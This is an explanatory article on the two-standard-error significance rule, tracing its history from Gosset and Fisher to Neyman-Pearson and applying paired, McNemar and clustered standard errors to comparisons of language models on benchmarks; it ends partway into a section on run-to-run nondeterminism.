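# Does the Two-Standard-Error Rule for Statistical Significance Hold When Machine-Learning Models Are Compared?

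## What the two-standard-error rule says and where it came from

The two-standard-error rule is a rule of thumb for deciding whether a measured difference is more than luck. A difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error, which is how far the measurement would typically move if someone gathered the data again. The rule took shape in agricultural research in the early twentieth century and later became routine in medicine, psychology and economics. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare models, for example to decide whether a gap of a few points between two language models tested on the same questions is more than luck.

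### The terms, on one small example

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models, usually by the share each model gets right. If Model A gets 730 questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark and Model B gets 700, A scores 73 percent and B scores 70 percent. The effect, meaning the quantity being tested, is the difference of 3 percentage points.

A did better on those 1,000 questions, and no statistical test is needed to show that. The uncertainty is about the larger stock of similar questions they represent, because a different 1,000 would have produced different scores. The British statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) based his account of testing on this idea in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. He treated a sample as a draw from an infinite hypothetical population, and he gave the name "tests of significance" to methods for judging whether a second sample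 differs enough from the first to suggest a different population.

The standard deviation describes how widely individual values spread around their mean. If each of B's answers is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is √(0.70 × 0.30), or about 0.46. The standard error describes how much an estimate, here the mean score, would typically vary with new data. For independent questions, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is 0.46 / √1,000, or about 1.45 percentage points. People often confuse the two, but using ten times as many questions would leave the standard deviation unchanged and cut the standard error to under half a percentage point.

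The 3-point difference between A and B has its own standard error, which depends on both models' scores and on how often they miss the same questions. Suppose this standard error is 1.5 points. The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, so here it is 3 / 1.5 = 2, which is exactly the rule's threshold.

To attach a probability to that 2, the analyst starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption under test, which here is that the true difference between the models is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* likens this reasoning to proof by contradiction, because the analyst assumes there is no effect and then checks whether the data fit that assumption. For a z-score of 2, the p-value is about 4.6 percent. A difference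 is called significant when its p-value is below a chosen threshold, customarily 5 percent, so this one is significant. A significant difference can still be unimportant.

A 95 percent confidence interval expresses the same calculation as a range. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives 3 ± 2.94, or 0.06 to 5.94 points. Across many repeated samples, 95 percent of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. Such an interval excludes zero exactly when the z-score is beyond 1.96, so this one, with a z-score of 2, only just excludes it. The interval is much more informative than a verdict of significance alone, because it shows that the data are compatible with a lead for A of almost nothing or of nearly 6 points.

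### Where the two comes from

An average over many independent questions tends to follow the bell-shaped normal curve, even when the individual scores are only ones and zeros. Fisher noted that many statistics approach this form as the sample grows, and said this was why people customarily assumed it and worked with standard errors alone. So if the true difference is zero, the z-scores from repeated experiments cluster around 0, and their frequency at a distance z is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Large z-scores quickly become rare because the exponent contains the square of the distance.

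The multiplier depends on how often luck alone is allowed to produce a significant result. If that rate is 5 percent, split evenly between the two ends of the normal curve, each tail holds 2.5 percent. The upper cut-off is then the point with 97.5 percent of the area below it, which is 1.96 standard errors above the mean. Rounding the multiplier up to 2 lowers the rate to about 4.6 percent, or 1 in 22.

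| Distance from zero, in standard errors | Share of results further out, both tails together | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 3 |
| 1.645 | 10% | 10 |
| 1.96 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 22 |
| 2.576 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 370 |

Both tails count because a 3-point lead for B would have been as striking as one for A. An analyst who had decided in advance to test only whether A is better would count one tail, halving the 4.6 percent to 2.3. The 5 percent threshold was chosen mostly for convenience, and nothing in the curve favours it over 10 or 1 percent.

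The calculation also depends on four conditions that the rule in its short form leaves out:

- The estimate is roughly normal. With a few dozen questions, or with scores close to 0 or 100 percent, the shares in the table can be badly off.
- The standard error is correct. Suppose that the analyst has written down 1.5 points when the true figure is 2. Two equally good models would then show a gap of 3 points or more in 13 percent of experiments, and the analyst would believe the figure to be under 5.
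- The analyst fixed the comparison in advance. The 1 in 22 describes a single test. Someone who looks through many pairs of models and then tests the widest gap will find "significance" far more often.
- The null value is worth testing. Ruling out a difference of exactly zero is useful only if zero was a serious possibility, or if ruling it out would change what somebody does next.

### Three probable errors

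Well before Fisher wrote his textbook, experimenters used a threshold of about two standard errors, but they expressed it as three probable errors. The probable error is the distance from the centre that half of all results exceed. On a normal curve it equals 0.6745 standard errors, so three probable errors equal 2.02 standard errors and leave 4.3 percent of results in the two tails. The idea of statistical significance is older still, and *Further thoughts on P* traces it to a paper that Francis Edgeworth published in 1885 for the fiftieth anniversary of London's statistical society.

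William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", recorded the three-probable-error habit in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908). The paper is mainly about small samples, which give unreliable standard errors. Gosset calculated tables to correct for this, and they are the origin of today's t distribution. While explaining how far the tables needed to go, he mentioned that odds of 50 to 1 correspond to three probable errors on the normal curve, and that "for most purposes it would be considered significant". He gave no argument for the standard and evidently expected readers to recognise it.

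Gosset's 50 to 1 and Fisher's 1 in 22 are nearly the same threshold, although Gosset's looks much stricter. Gosset's tables give the probability that the population mean lies below some limit, so his odds count only one tail. Three probable errors leave about 2.15 percent in one tail, which makes the odds 45 to 1, close to his round figure. Counting both tails, as Fisher did, lowers the odds to about 22 to 1.

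Two years later, *The Interpretation of Experimental Results* (1910), by the Cambridge agricultural scientist Wood and astronomer Stratton, applied the probable error to farm trials. They put the probable error at about 14 percent of the weight gain for one animal on a fattening ration, and at about 5 percent of the crop for a field experiment. They calculated that an ordinary feeding trial needed 29 animals on each ration to reach a precision of 10 percent. For drawing a conclusion, they recommended odds of at least 30 to 1, which they regarded as practical certainty. Odds of 30 to 1 correspond to 3.17 probable errors, or 2.14 standard errors, when both tails are counted. Within a few years, American agricultural stations that adopted the recommendation were rounding it to three probable errors.

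Fisher states the rule while explaining the normal curve. He gives 1.96, "or nearly 2", as the value that a deviation exceeds 1 time in 20, and writes that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit" when judging significance. In the next sentence he rounds 1.96 to 2, and in the one after that he uses the corresponding probability, 1 in 22. On the following page he calls three probable errors "effectively equivalent" to two standard errors, and says that the probable error has nothing to recommend it except that it is commonly used. He also used two standard errors either side of a sample mean to give a range for the population mean. From the heights of 1,164 men, with a mean of 68.64 inches, he concluded that the population mean probably lay between 68.48 and 68.80 inches.

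The only justification in the passage is convenience. Michael Cowles and Caroline Davis argued in 1982 that Fisher was restating an existing convention. According to Lehmann's (1993) summary of their case in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, three probable errors and two standard deviations were both established levels before Fisher, and both correspond to roughly 5 percent. The older texts support their argument. Gosset reported a standard in common use, and Fisher himself pointed out that his threshold coincided with the old one.

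Fisher did move the convention from a multiple of an error to a round probability, 1 in 20, and his tables made that probability hard to avoid. Earlier testers had worked with a full table of the normal curve and could look up an approximate p-value for any result. For the newer small-sample tests, Lehmann explains, Fisher printed only selected points of each distribution, so a reader could tell whether a result passed the 5 percent or 1 percent line but could not look up its exact p-value. Lehmann calls this decision very influential, and it probably did more to establish the threshold than Fisher's word "convenient" did.

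Practice varied even at Rothamsted, the agricultural research station north of London where Fisher worked. When the station began to print standard errors with its results, its note *The Use of the Standard Error in Field Experiments* (1926) gave a working rule that differences above three standard errors were significant. The note does not say whether this means the standard error of one treatment's average or of the difference between two. If it means the standard error of one average, the rule nearly agrees with the two-standard-error rule, because three standard errors of one average equal about 2.1 standard errors of a difference between two equally precise ones. The note also states that a standard error represents the real errors of an experiment only if chance decides which plot gets which treatment. Under a systematic layout, the estimate may miss some of the real error.

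### Fisher's rule as a guide to further work

Fisher wrote that researchers using the two-standard-deviation criterion would "follow up a negative result only once in 22 trials", even if the statistics were their only guide. On this view, the harm of a false alarm is a wasted follow-up. He added that small effects would still escape notice if there were too few data, and that lowering the standard of significance would not fix this.

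*The Use of the Summary Tables* (1930), a note in Rothamsted Research's report for 1929, shows how the station where the modern rule took shape applied it. For safety, the station ignored as "insignificant" any difference of less than twice its standard error, because chance could always account for it. This step was necessary, but "only a preliminary" to interpretation. Once a difference was clearly significant, it mattered little whether the odds against chance were 100 to 1 or 1,000,000 to 1. The station then considered the size of the gain in crop and whether it paid for the fertiliser. The note is less cautious about differences only slightly greater than two standard errors, which it says "must be ascribed" to genuine effects. This goes further than treating such differences as a reason to follow something up, and the station evidently held both attitudes.

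In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) set a much higher bar for scientific facts, which he considered "experimentally established only if a properly designed experiment rarely fails" to reach the chosen level of significance. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) takes this to mean that significance served to filter out weak experiments: an experiment that failed to reject the null hypothesis was nearly useless by itself, but rejecting it was not enough to establish a discovery. The same post quotes Fisher in 1929 calling the 1-in-20 level "arbitrary, but convenient".

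Fisher's 1926 standard, an experiment that "rarely fails" to reach significance, is much more demanding than a single z-score of 2. In the model comparison, suppose that A's true lead is 3 points and the standard error is 1.5. Repeated experiments would scatter around 3, and only 52 percent of them would be significant at the 5 percent level. For 19 in 20 to be significant, the true lead would have to be about 3.6 standard errors (1.96 plus 1.64), which is 5.4 points here. Alternatively, the standard error would have to shrink to 0.83 points, which would take more than three times as many questions.

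### Neyman and Pearson's rule for decisions

The Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson asked what makes one test better than another, a question Fisher had left alone, and in doing so they changed the purpose of the threshold. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could "by itself provide any valuable evidence" about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. Under such a rule, a researcher calculates a chosen quantity from the data, rejects the hypothesis if the quantity exceeds a chosen cut-off, and otherwise accepts it. The rule limits how often its user will reject true hypotheses over a long series of cases, but it does not show whether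 the hypothesis is true in any particular case.

Two kinds of error are then possible: rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. The best test, in this theory, makes the second error as rare as possible while holding the first below a fixed limit. A test's power is the probability that a difference of a given true size will turn out significant, so calculating it requires specifying that size first. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice of limit to a problem of Laplace's about how many votes a court of judges should need for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger to the public. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator".

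Suppose a company will replace Model B with Model A if the test rejects the null hypothesis. The standard error is again 1.5 points, and a true lead of 3 points would make the switch worthwhile. With a 5 percent limit on false switches, the company would miss a 3-point lead 48 percent of the time. Tightening the limit to 1 percent raises the misses to 72 percent, and relaxing it to 10 percent lowers them to 36 percent. If switching costs little and a 3-point gain is valuable, the 5 percent limit is probably too strict. In this framework, a multiplier of two suits only one particular balance between the harm from false switches and the harm from missed gains, and the company's balance may be different.

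Fisher rejected much of this. He considered power incalculable because it depends on an effect whose true size nobody knows, although he accepted that a sensitive experiment is better than an insensitive one. Lehmann replies that power calculations remain useful for planning how much data to collect, and most statisticians have sided with him there. Fisher also came to object to fixed significance levels, and wrote late in life that no scientific worker rejects hypotheses at the same level from year to year and in all circumstances. Lehmann is rightly surprised by this objection, because it was Fisher, not Neyman and Pearson, who had recommended a standard level. In 1935 Fisher wrote that experimenters were prepared to ignore all results that fell short of it.

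Neyman and Pearson had, however, built on Fisher's tables. Pearson told Neyman in a 1978 letter, quoted by Lehmann, that without Fisher's 5 and 1 percent tables the idea of controlling the first kind of error "would not have come so readily". Lehmann concludes that the two theories complement each other in their main practical aspects, although Fisher and Neyman fought bitterly over the philosophy.

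### How practice merged the two

Most researchers learned neither theory in its original form. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2016) blames textbook writers in the social sciences, whose bestselling statistics books from the 1940s onward presented the rival systems as if they were a single method that anyone could apply mechanically. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* dates the mixture slightly later, to the 1950s. It attributes the practice of setting the null hypothesis against an alternative to Neyman and Pearson, and the focus on trying to reject the null to Fisher. According to Perezgonzalez's *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?* (2015), the mixture usually follows Neyman and Pearson in procedure and Fisher in philosophy, in proportions that vary from one textbook author to the next.

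Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025) disputes this history, calling the hybrid a myth and arguing that psychologists kept doing what Fisher had taught. Fixed thresholds came from the printed tables used before computers. Marking results with one star for 5 percent and two for 1 percent continued Fisher's habit of grading evidence. Textbooks mentioned the second kind of error but rarely tied it to a specific effect size, and researchers seldom calculated its probability.

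That last point is persuasive, and it suggests that "merger" overstates what happened. Researchers adopted the vocabulary of error rates without doing the calculation that gives it meaning. But the dissent criticizes Fisher's followers too little, since researchers also dropped his demand for experiments that rarely fail. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* points out that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, despite their quarrels, agreed that scientific inference should not be mechanical. Modern critics of significance thresholds have mostly objected to the mechanical version, in which an analyst with a z-score of 2 announces a finding without having repeated the experiment or worked out beforehand how often it would miss a real difference.

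## The standard error of a difference between two models

The earlier example used an assumed standard error of 1.5 points for A's lead. In practice the analyst has to calculate it, and two published scores are not enough to do so. The standard error also depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong and on whether the questions are related.

Suppose Model A gets 400 of the 500 questions on a new benchmark right (80 percent) and Model B gets 380 right (76 percent). A leads by 4 percentage points, or 20 questions.

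### Combining two uncertain scores

By the formula for a single score, A's standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or 1.79 points, and B's is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or 1.91 points. The two-standard-error rule needs neither of these. It needs the standard error of the gap, which changes whenever either score changes. If the two scores vary independently, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up:

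standard error of the difference = √(1.79² + 1.91²) = 2.62 points

The variances add even though the analyst subtracts the scores, because a low score for B by chance widens the gap just as a high score for A by chance does. The z-score is 4 / 2.62, or 1.53, and the p-value is about 13 percent, so A's lead is not significant.

Dividing the gap by A's standard error alone would have given 2.24, making the gap look significant. When two equally good models have independent scores, this shortcut makes the gap between them look significant in about 17 percent of experiments instead of 5 percent.

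Miller (2024) calls this the unpaired analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model benchmarks. It is the right analysis when each model answered its own random selection of questions, because A's questions may have been easier. If both models answered the same 500 questions, neither had an easier set, and the unpaired formula usually overstates the noise.

### Comparing the answers question by question

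A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question, which is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. These 500 differences average 4 points, the same gap as before. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √500.

Suppose A alone is right on 50 questions and B alone on 30. Each of these 80 disagreements has a squared difference of 1, so the average squared difference is 80 / 500, or 0.16. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.04², leaves a variance of 0.1584. The standard error is √(0.1584 / 500), or 1.78 points, and the z-score is 2.25. A's lead is now significant, with a p-value of about 2.5 percent.

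Suppose instead that A alone is right on 85 questions and B alone on 65. The scores are still 80 and 76 percent, but the models now disagree on 150 questions. The variance rises to 0.2984 and the standard error to 2.44 points. The z-score falls to 1.64, so A's lead is no longer significant.

The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance, which measures how far the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions:

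Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

For right-or-wrong answers, the covariance is the share of questions that both models get right, minus the share expected if their successes were unrelated. The expected share is 0.80 × 0.76, or 60.8 percent. With the 50–30 split, both models are right on 350 questions, or 70 percent, so the covariance is 0.092. The variance is 0.16 + 0.1824 − 0.184, which is 0.1584 again. With the 85–65 split, both models are right on 63 percent of questions, so the covariance is only 0.022.

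Many other splits produce the same two scores:

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the difference | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.88 points | 4.56 | under 0.001 |
| 50 | 30 | 1.78 points | 2.25 | 0.025 |
| 85 | 65 | 2.44 points | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| 96 | 76 | 2.62 points | 1.53 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 100 | 2.96 points | 1.35 | 0.18 |

In the top row, A correctly answers every question that B does, plus 20 more. The 96–76 split in the table is what we would expect if the two models' successes were unrelated, and it gives the same standard error as the unpaired calculation. In the bottom row, the models never fail on the same question, and pairing makes the standard error larger than the unpaired one. A 20-question lead reaches two standard errors only if the models disagree on at most 100 of the 500 questions.

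Pairing usually reduces the standard error because questions differ in difficulty. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, treats each result as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the test question and leftover noise. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on the same question cancels the question's effect, so differences in difficulty no longer add to the noise.

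Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and expects question scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. If two models have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller works through such a case and arrives at a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

Pairing does not always reduce the standard error. Williams gives counts from an experiment in which a graph neural network and a large language model each picked out the naturally occurring sentence from pairs that mixed Danish and English. On 1,000 pairs, the network scored 78.7 percent and the language model 74.8 percent, a gap much like the one between A and B. Both were right on 58.9 percent of the pairs, almost exactly the share expected if their successes were unrelated. The paired and unpaired standard errors are therefore both 1.89 points.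 The two systems worked in very different ways, and sentence pairs that were hard for one were apparently no harder than average for the other.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, the paired z-score simplifies. Let b be the number of questions that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total. Then:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

McNemar's test (1947) uses the same calculation without the last term under the square root. That term is tiny unless one model is far ahead. In the 50–30 case, it subtracts 0.8 from 80, and dropping it changes z from 2.25 to 2.24.

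Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, favour neither, so the analyst sets them aside. If the models are equally good, A is as likely as B to win each of the 80 remaining questions, as in a fair coin toss. Eighty tosses give 40 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √80 / 2, or 4.5. A's 50 wins are 10 more than expected, or 2.24 standard deviations. With the 85–65 split, A again has 10 more wins than expected, but 150 tosses have a standard deviation of 6.1, so the excess is 1.63 standard deviations.

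Most textbooks square the result and compare (b − c)² / (b + c) with 3.84, the square of 1.96. Williams gives a version with a "continuity correction", which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring, because counts change in whole steps and the normal curve is smooth. The corrected value is 4.51 for the 50–30 split, which is still significant, and 2.41 for the 85–65 split, which is still not. For the Danish–English sentences, where the disagreements split 198 to 159, Williams reports a just-significant p-value of 0.045. The normal curve is a poor approximation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, and the software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* then uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead.

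McNemar's test is therefore a form of the two-standard-error rule for paired right-or-wrong answers. For benchmarks that award partial credit, the analyst needs the more general calculation from the question-by-question differences.

Many evaluators use a third method, the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 questions from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the gap varies. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that the bootstrap, the direct variance formula and the coin-toss test give essentially the same answer. The methods agree only if each redrawn question keeps both models' answers. Redrawing the questions separately for each model breaks the pairing and gives the unpaired standard error of 2.62 points again.

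### Overlapping error bars

Charts of benchmark results often show an error bar around each model's score. Two models can differ significantly even if their bars overlap. In the example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 76.5 to 83.5 for A and from 72.3 to 79.7 for B. These intervals overlap by about 3 points, yet with the 50–30 split A's lead is significant.

Requiring that two models' 95 percent error bars not overlap is too strict a test of significance, even when the scores are independent. If each score has a standard error s, the bars separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is significant at the 5 percent level. A gap of 3.92s corresponds to a z-score of 2.77, or a p-value of about 0.6 percent. Pairing the scores by question usually makes the test even stricter, because each model's bar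 includes noise from question difficulty that largely cancels in the difference.

*Error bars*, a University of Edinburgh note for machine-learning students, calls treating overlapping error bars as a tie "common — but usually wrong". In its extreme example, model A's error is 0.1 lower than model B's on every one of 1,000 test cases. The standard error of each model's average could be 0.5, so the bars would overlap almost completely, but there would be no serious doubt that A was better because the difference never varies.

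Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Many charts show error bars of only one standard error, a practice that *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* calls "incredibly common" in AI laboratories' reports. The paper warns that a model whose bar does not overlap the others is not necessarily the clear winner. In the 500-question example, one-standard-error bars would run from 78.2 to 81.8 for A and from 74.1 to 77.9 for B. These bars do not overlap, although the unpaired z-score is only 1.53.

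Switching to 95 percent bars, as that post recommends, prevents false wins, but readers will still see false ties. An interval for the difference itself is better. That interval is 0.5 to 7.5 points for the 50–30 split and −0.8 to 8.8 points for the 85–65 split.

The paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has an item on statistical significance, but Williams notes that it mainly covers error bars for each algorithm, which take no account of pairing. Choosing a different error bar for each model would not solve the problem, because the standard error of a difference depends on which two models are compared. Wang points out that the difference between two similar models may have a small standard error, while the difference between either of them and a third, very different model has a large one.

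### When only the scores are public

A reader who has only the two published scores cannot count the questions on which the models disagree. The cautious choice is the unpaired formula, which Chandrahas uses for this reason. When the models tend to get the same questions wrong, this formula overstates the standard error, so a reader who uses it will miss some real differences.

Wang offers a sharper estimate. Using question-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that on most benchmarks the paired variance is close to the variance of one model's own scores. If p is that model's share of correct answers:

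Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)

The standard error of the difference is then about the same as the standard error of a single score. The shortcut that fails for independent scores is therefore roughly right for most pairs of language models that answered the same questions. The formula also predicts how often two models disagree, because the paired variance is nearly equal to the share of questions that only one of them answers correctly. Two models that score near 80 percent should disagree on about 16 percent of questions, and two that score near 50 percent should disagree on about 25 percent.

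Wang explains the pattern with a simple model of question difficulty. On each question, both language models have the same chance u of being right, and they answer independently. Across questions, u follows a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so most questions are either easy for both models or hard for both. The chance that exactly one model is right is 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) across questions.

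Pairing considerably reduces the gap needed for significance on small benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a typical paired one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, the project's website, lists the single-model and paired standard errors for each benchmark, so a reader can look up the paired figure instead of approximating it.

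Chandrahas's data show how much the choice can matter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9 percent and GPT-4o 89.1. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.37 points, which gives a z-score of about 2.2. Wang's approximation gives 0.26 points and a z-score of about 3. (Chandrahas used the unpaired test, allowed for testing 36 pairs of models at once, and did not find the gap significant.)

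The approximation describes typical pairs of models and may be wrong for a particular pair. In the 500-question example, it gives a standard error of 1.79 points, which is almost exactly right for the 50–30 split but much too small for the 85–65 split. A reader who has only the scores can use two cut-offs. A gap of more than 2.8 single-model standard errors, here 5 points, is significant even by the unpaired formula. A gap of less than 2, here 3.6 points, is probably not significant unless the models are unusually alike. The 4-point lead lies between these cut-offs, so the question-level answers are needed to determine whether it is significant.

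Wang also lists exceptions. When models score near chance on multiple-choice questions, their correct guesses are unrelated, and the unpaired formula is more accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, two results from a system called SWE-Fixer did not fit the pattern. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers for correctness, so the approximation may not hold for other kinds of scoring. Wang also did not correct for questions that come in related groups, and on some benchmarks that correction is larger than the gain from pairing.

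### Questions that come in groups

Every formula so far treats the questions as independent. Many benchmarks include related questions by design, such as several questions about one passage of text or one problem translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one passage give less information about the model's accuracy than five questions about different passages.

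Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. The analyst takes each question's deviation from the overall average, multiplies it by the deviation of every other question in the same group, and adds up these products over all the groups. Then:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (sum of the products) / n²

If the questions in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. When every group has m questions and the correlation between questions in the same group is ρ, the formula simplifies to the ordinary standard error times √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

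Suppose the 500 questions come in 100 groups of 5, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.3 within groups. The multiplier is √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.48. For the 50–30 split, the standard error rises from 1.78 to 2.64 points and the z-score falls from 2.25 to about 1.5. The grouping cancels the whole benefit of pairing. The 500 questions give about as much information as 227 independent ones, or as 100 if the correlation were perfect.

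Miller measured the size of the correction for single-model scores on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

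On DROP, the ordinary formula understates the standard error by a factor of three, and the 9,622 questions provide only as much information as about 1,040 independent ones. RACE-H has just over three questions per passage, and its standard error needs little correction. Applying the equal-group formula to the MGSM figures gives a correlation of about 0.28 within groups, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow.

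These ratios do not carry over directly to a comparison of two models. For a comparison, the analyst applies the same formula to the question-by-question differences in score, and the relevant correlation is between those differences. A passage whose questions both models get wrong produces a run of zeros, which adds little noise. If only A does well on a passage's subject, the result is a run of +1s, and a few such passages can account for most of A's lead.

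Miller's invented example of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how paired and clustered standard errors can overturn the conclusion from counting wins. Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks, leading by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The standard errors of the differences are 2.1 points on HumanEval, 1.7 on MGSM and 0.7 on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. The z-scores are about 1.5, 1.6 and 3.6, so only Galleon's lead is significant, although it is the smallest.

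A simpler remedy is to average within each group and treat the averages as the data. Williams did this when comparing programs that judged, for each second of video, whether a given mouse was visible. The test set had 20,343 cases, but they came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a video clip. Because consecutive seconds of one clip are nearly the same observation, Williams used the 176 averages, and calls this choice conservative. When the groups are of equal size, averaging gives practically the same standard error as Miller's formula.

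The analyst needs to know where the benchmark's builders found their material to decide which questions belong together, because no formula can determine this. Several programming tasks may come from one code repository, for example, or many puzzles from one template. Repeated answers by one model to the same question also form a group, and counting them as separate questions makes the standard error too small.

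### Are the questions a random sample?

All these standard errors assume, as Miller states, that the questions are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of similar questions, which is the same idea as Fisher's imaginary population.

The assumption is standard in machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark score as an estimate of a model's average performance on new cases from a fixed but unknown distribution. The method assumes that the test cases are a sample from that distribution and that they are independent of the models. If A's developers trained it on some of the 500 questions, A's lead doesn't show how the models would compare on new questions, and the standard error won't reveal the problem.

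One objection is that few benchmarks use random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1 percent used random sampling for at least some of their questions, including 7.0 percent that used it exclusively. Another 12.3 percent used only convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data were readily available, and a further 27.0 percent used it in part. More than half deliberately chose at least some items to cover a defined range of tasks.

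This objection is correct about how people build benchmarks, and it limits what a standard error can show. A standard error accounts for random variation in which questions are drawn, but not for bias in how they are selected. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance with larger numbers. Adding another thousand AIME questions would shrink the standard error but would not reduce this bias.

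The way a benchmark's questions were selected can also distort the standard error. If the builders took most of the questions from a few sources, the questions are effectively clustered, and the ordinary formula underestimates the standard error. If they balanced topics and difficulty levels, a second benchmark built the same way would resemble the first more closely than a random draw would, and the formula overestimates the standard error.

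Most people who compare models want to know about more than one list of questions, so the wider population of questions still matters. Wang accepts that the specific questions can matter in themselves, as in a driving test whose questions are published in advance or an attempt on a famous open problem. But most benchmarks are meant to measure an underlying ability, so the choice of questions is a source of error. Bean and colleagues likewise describe a benchmark's items as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and recommend random or stratified sampling (random draws within each category) to make the sample representative. For claims about ability, the standard error is best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty, because it assumes the questions were drawn at random. If A's lead could be noise even under that assumption, an unrepresentative selection is not a reason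 to trust it more.

An evaluator can also limit a claim to the questions in the benchmark, without treating them as a sample from a larger population. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard-error formula gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

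*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) defends the narrower target for reporting results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. A repeat of the evaluation would use those problems again, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. The argument is sound if the conclusion is also about those problems. The standard error for "A beats B on these 500 questions" is much smaller than the one for "A is better than B at this kind of question", but a company choosing a model for its own work usually needs to know whether the second claim is true. Even the first claim is somewhat uncertain, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

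## Answers that change from run to run

Model A scored 80 percent on the 500 questions. If the analyst gives it the same questions again, it might score 78.6 or 81.2 percent, even though the model has not changed.

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

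Rounding often makes a model's answer to the same prompt change from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Users cannot control how busy the server is, so to them the rounding is effectively random. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small early differences can grow into different chains of thought.

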